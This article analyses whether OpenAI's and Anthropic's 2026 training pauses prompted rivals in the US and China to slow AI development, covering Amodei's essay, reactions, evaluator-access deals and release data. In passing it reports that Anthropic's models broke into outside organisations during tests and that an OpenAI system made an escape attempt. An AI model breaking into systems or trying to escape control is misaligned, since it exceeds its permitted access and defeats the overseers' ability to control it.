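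Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she suspects the real one is "the larger, the better". If she is right, no lead may ever be considered large enough.

The pauses so far were too short to test Amodei's limit. OpenAI's two dated training pauses add up to 25 days. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates that put Chinese models six to nine months behind. Even if the pauses delayed OpenAI's models by the full 25 days, the delay would be at most about a seventh of that lead. But OpenAI's lead over its American competitors, if it has one, is much smaller, so it could still lose customers to them.

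### How American competitors responded

Within a day or so, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all expressed support for Amodei. Donald Trump rejected the idea on 13 September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In his view, each company could decide for itself when to wait.

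Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Anthropic carried out its commitment first, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and internal tools, and could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

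On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and instead presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September.

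The level of access matters because tests of a finished model come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the July incident arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have found it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, because it wanted embedded evaluation work and soon got some from OpenAI, but its argument is sound.

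Altman's promise, made in answer to Amodei's essay and on the same day, is the clearest example of reciprocation in this case. It is less certain how much the promise changed what OpenAI did, because the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and the White House Accord would have called for outside evaluators anyway.

A company can match a promise on evaluators without matching a pause, since it can give evaluators office space and access to its systems and still train its models faster than before. Amodei put evaluators first because they would make a later agreement to slow down easier to check. No competitor is known to have promised to stop training for as long as OpenAI or Anthropic did.

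### What China said

Chinese officials and state media responded to the essay with hostility within days. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times, a state newspaper, gathered criticism from Chinese researchers, including Xiang Ligang, who noted that Amodei asked for restrictions to hold China back while accepting that its cooperation would eventually be needed.

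China Daily, another state newspaper, described the plan as a response to Chinese competition. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But China Daily's article also supported safety talks between the two governments, and Chinese standards bodies have warned that AI might escape human control. The newspaper objected more to Amodei's terms than to his account of the danger.

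Some reports also cite Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, who said that China wanted AI to develop for good and opposed attempts to smear it. Her remarks cannot be a reply to the essay, because she made them on 11 September, the day before it appeared, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

The only reported comment from inside a Chinese company came from a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on its V4.1 models. He rejected the call to slow down because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. He was apparently speaking for himself. The reported Chinese statements all concern Amodei's proposal, and none addresses the training that OpenAI had paused.

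### Why the releases prove little

Competitors kept releasing models throughout these weeks. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, according to Hindustan Times, and 9to5Mac reported xAI's Grok 4.6 two days later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 models released by ten Chinese companies in September. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* compares this with at least 10 to 12 new or updated models from the big American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports no sign of slowing.

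A model released in September began training earlier. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company starts training a new model every month and releases each one four months later. If it had stopped starting new models on 18 August, when OpenAI published its account, it could still have released models until about mid-December. Its September releases would have been the same whether or not it had stopped, so they are not evidence of whether it did.

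Smaller models may take less time to develop, and many of the Chinese releases were cheap, lightweight ones. But DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, two days before the essay. The longer trend doesn't show that Chinese companies rushed to exploit the pauses either. According to figures that United Daily News attributes to the website BenchLM, eight leading Chinese companies together released 2 new language models in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. Most of the increase came before OpenAI paused anything.

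Plans are better evidence of a competitor's response than releases, because they concern training that hasn't happened yet. On 22 September Alibaba said it planned to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its August flagship had about 2.4 trillion. Alibaba had probably been preparing the larger models for some time, but it evidently didn't see Amodei's essay as a reason to drop them.

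By late November some Chinese work was slowing. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly postponed releases. This followed the American pauses, but according to the reports the cause was a shortage of computing power after Washington restricted rentals of advanced chips. American companies' defences against distillation may also have slowed other Chinese developers. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which led the main public ranking.

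### Shared causes

OpenAI and Anthropic paused within a few weeks of each other, more likely because both had discovered similar failures in their own systems than because one followed the other. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, so it had reason to pause risky training whatever OpenAI did. The essay supports this explanation. Amodei gives two reasons to slow down, including the July incident, and OpenAI's pause is not one of them. He also urges every company to act as if the incident had happened to them.

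OpenAI's September pause began eight days after the essay, but OpenAI attributes it to the escape attempt that it discovered on 20 September. The essay and Altman's public support for it may have made a broad pause easier to order, but OpenAI probably would not have paused that week without the escape attempt.

Employees at several AI companies were also pressing for restraint before Amodei wrote his essay. In July, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international agreement, according to the Institute for Progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers were among them.

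There is no public record of Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers deciding to slow training because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused. Meta's delay of Muse comes closest, but Zuckerberg attributed it to Meta's own concerns. On the public evidence, all these developers' programmes count as "no change", though a delay of a few weeks inside a company would be invisible from outside.

### The missing evidence on training runs

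To find out whether a pause affected a competitor's training, one would need the competitor's training schedule from before the announcement, the dates its large runs started and stopped, and the amount of computing each used. If a run started late, one would also need a record of the reason, since the competitor may have been waiting for chips, fixing a bug or responding to an incident of its own.

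The companies have all this information but rarely publish it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators could still confirm the dates of a pause without revealing the size of the model. METR is well placed to do this at Anthropic. Whether evaluators could do it at OpenAI would depend on how much the November agreements let them see.

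Evidence of reciprocation, however, has to come from competitors of the two companies that announced the pauses. Google, Meta and xAI could give outside auditors the same access under the White House Accord, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can force them to include training schedules. Cloud providers also know when a customer's large clusters are busy, but some of these competitors run their own data centres. Chinese developers have no comparable arrangement, and one would probably require Beijing's agreement. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical means of verification.

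OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August but has not said when the run was originally due to start. It could publish that date immediately, which would let outsiders at least calculate how long it delayed the run.
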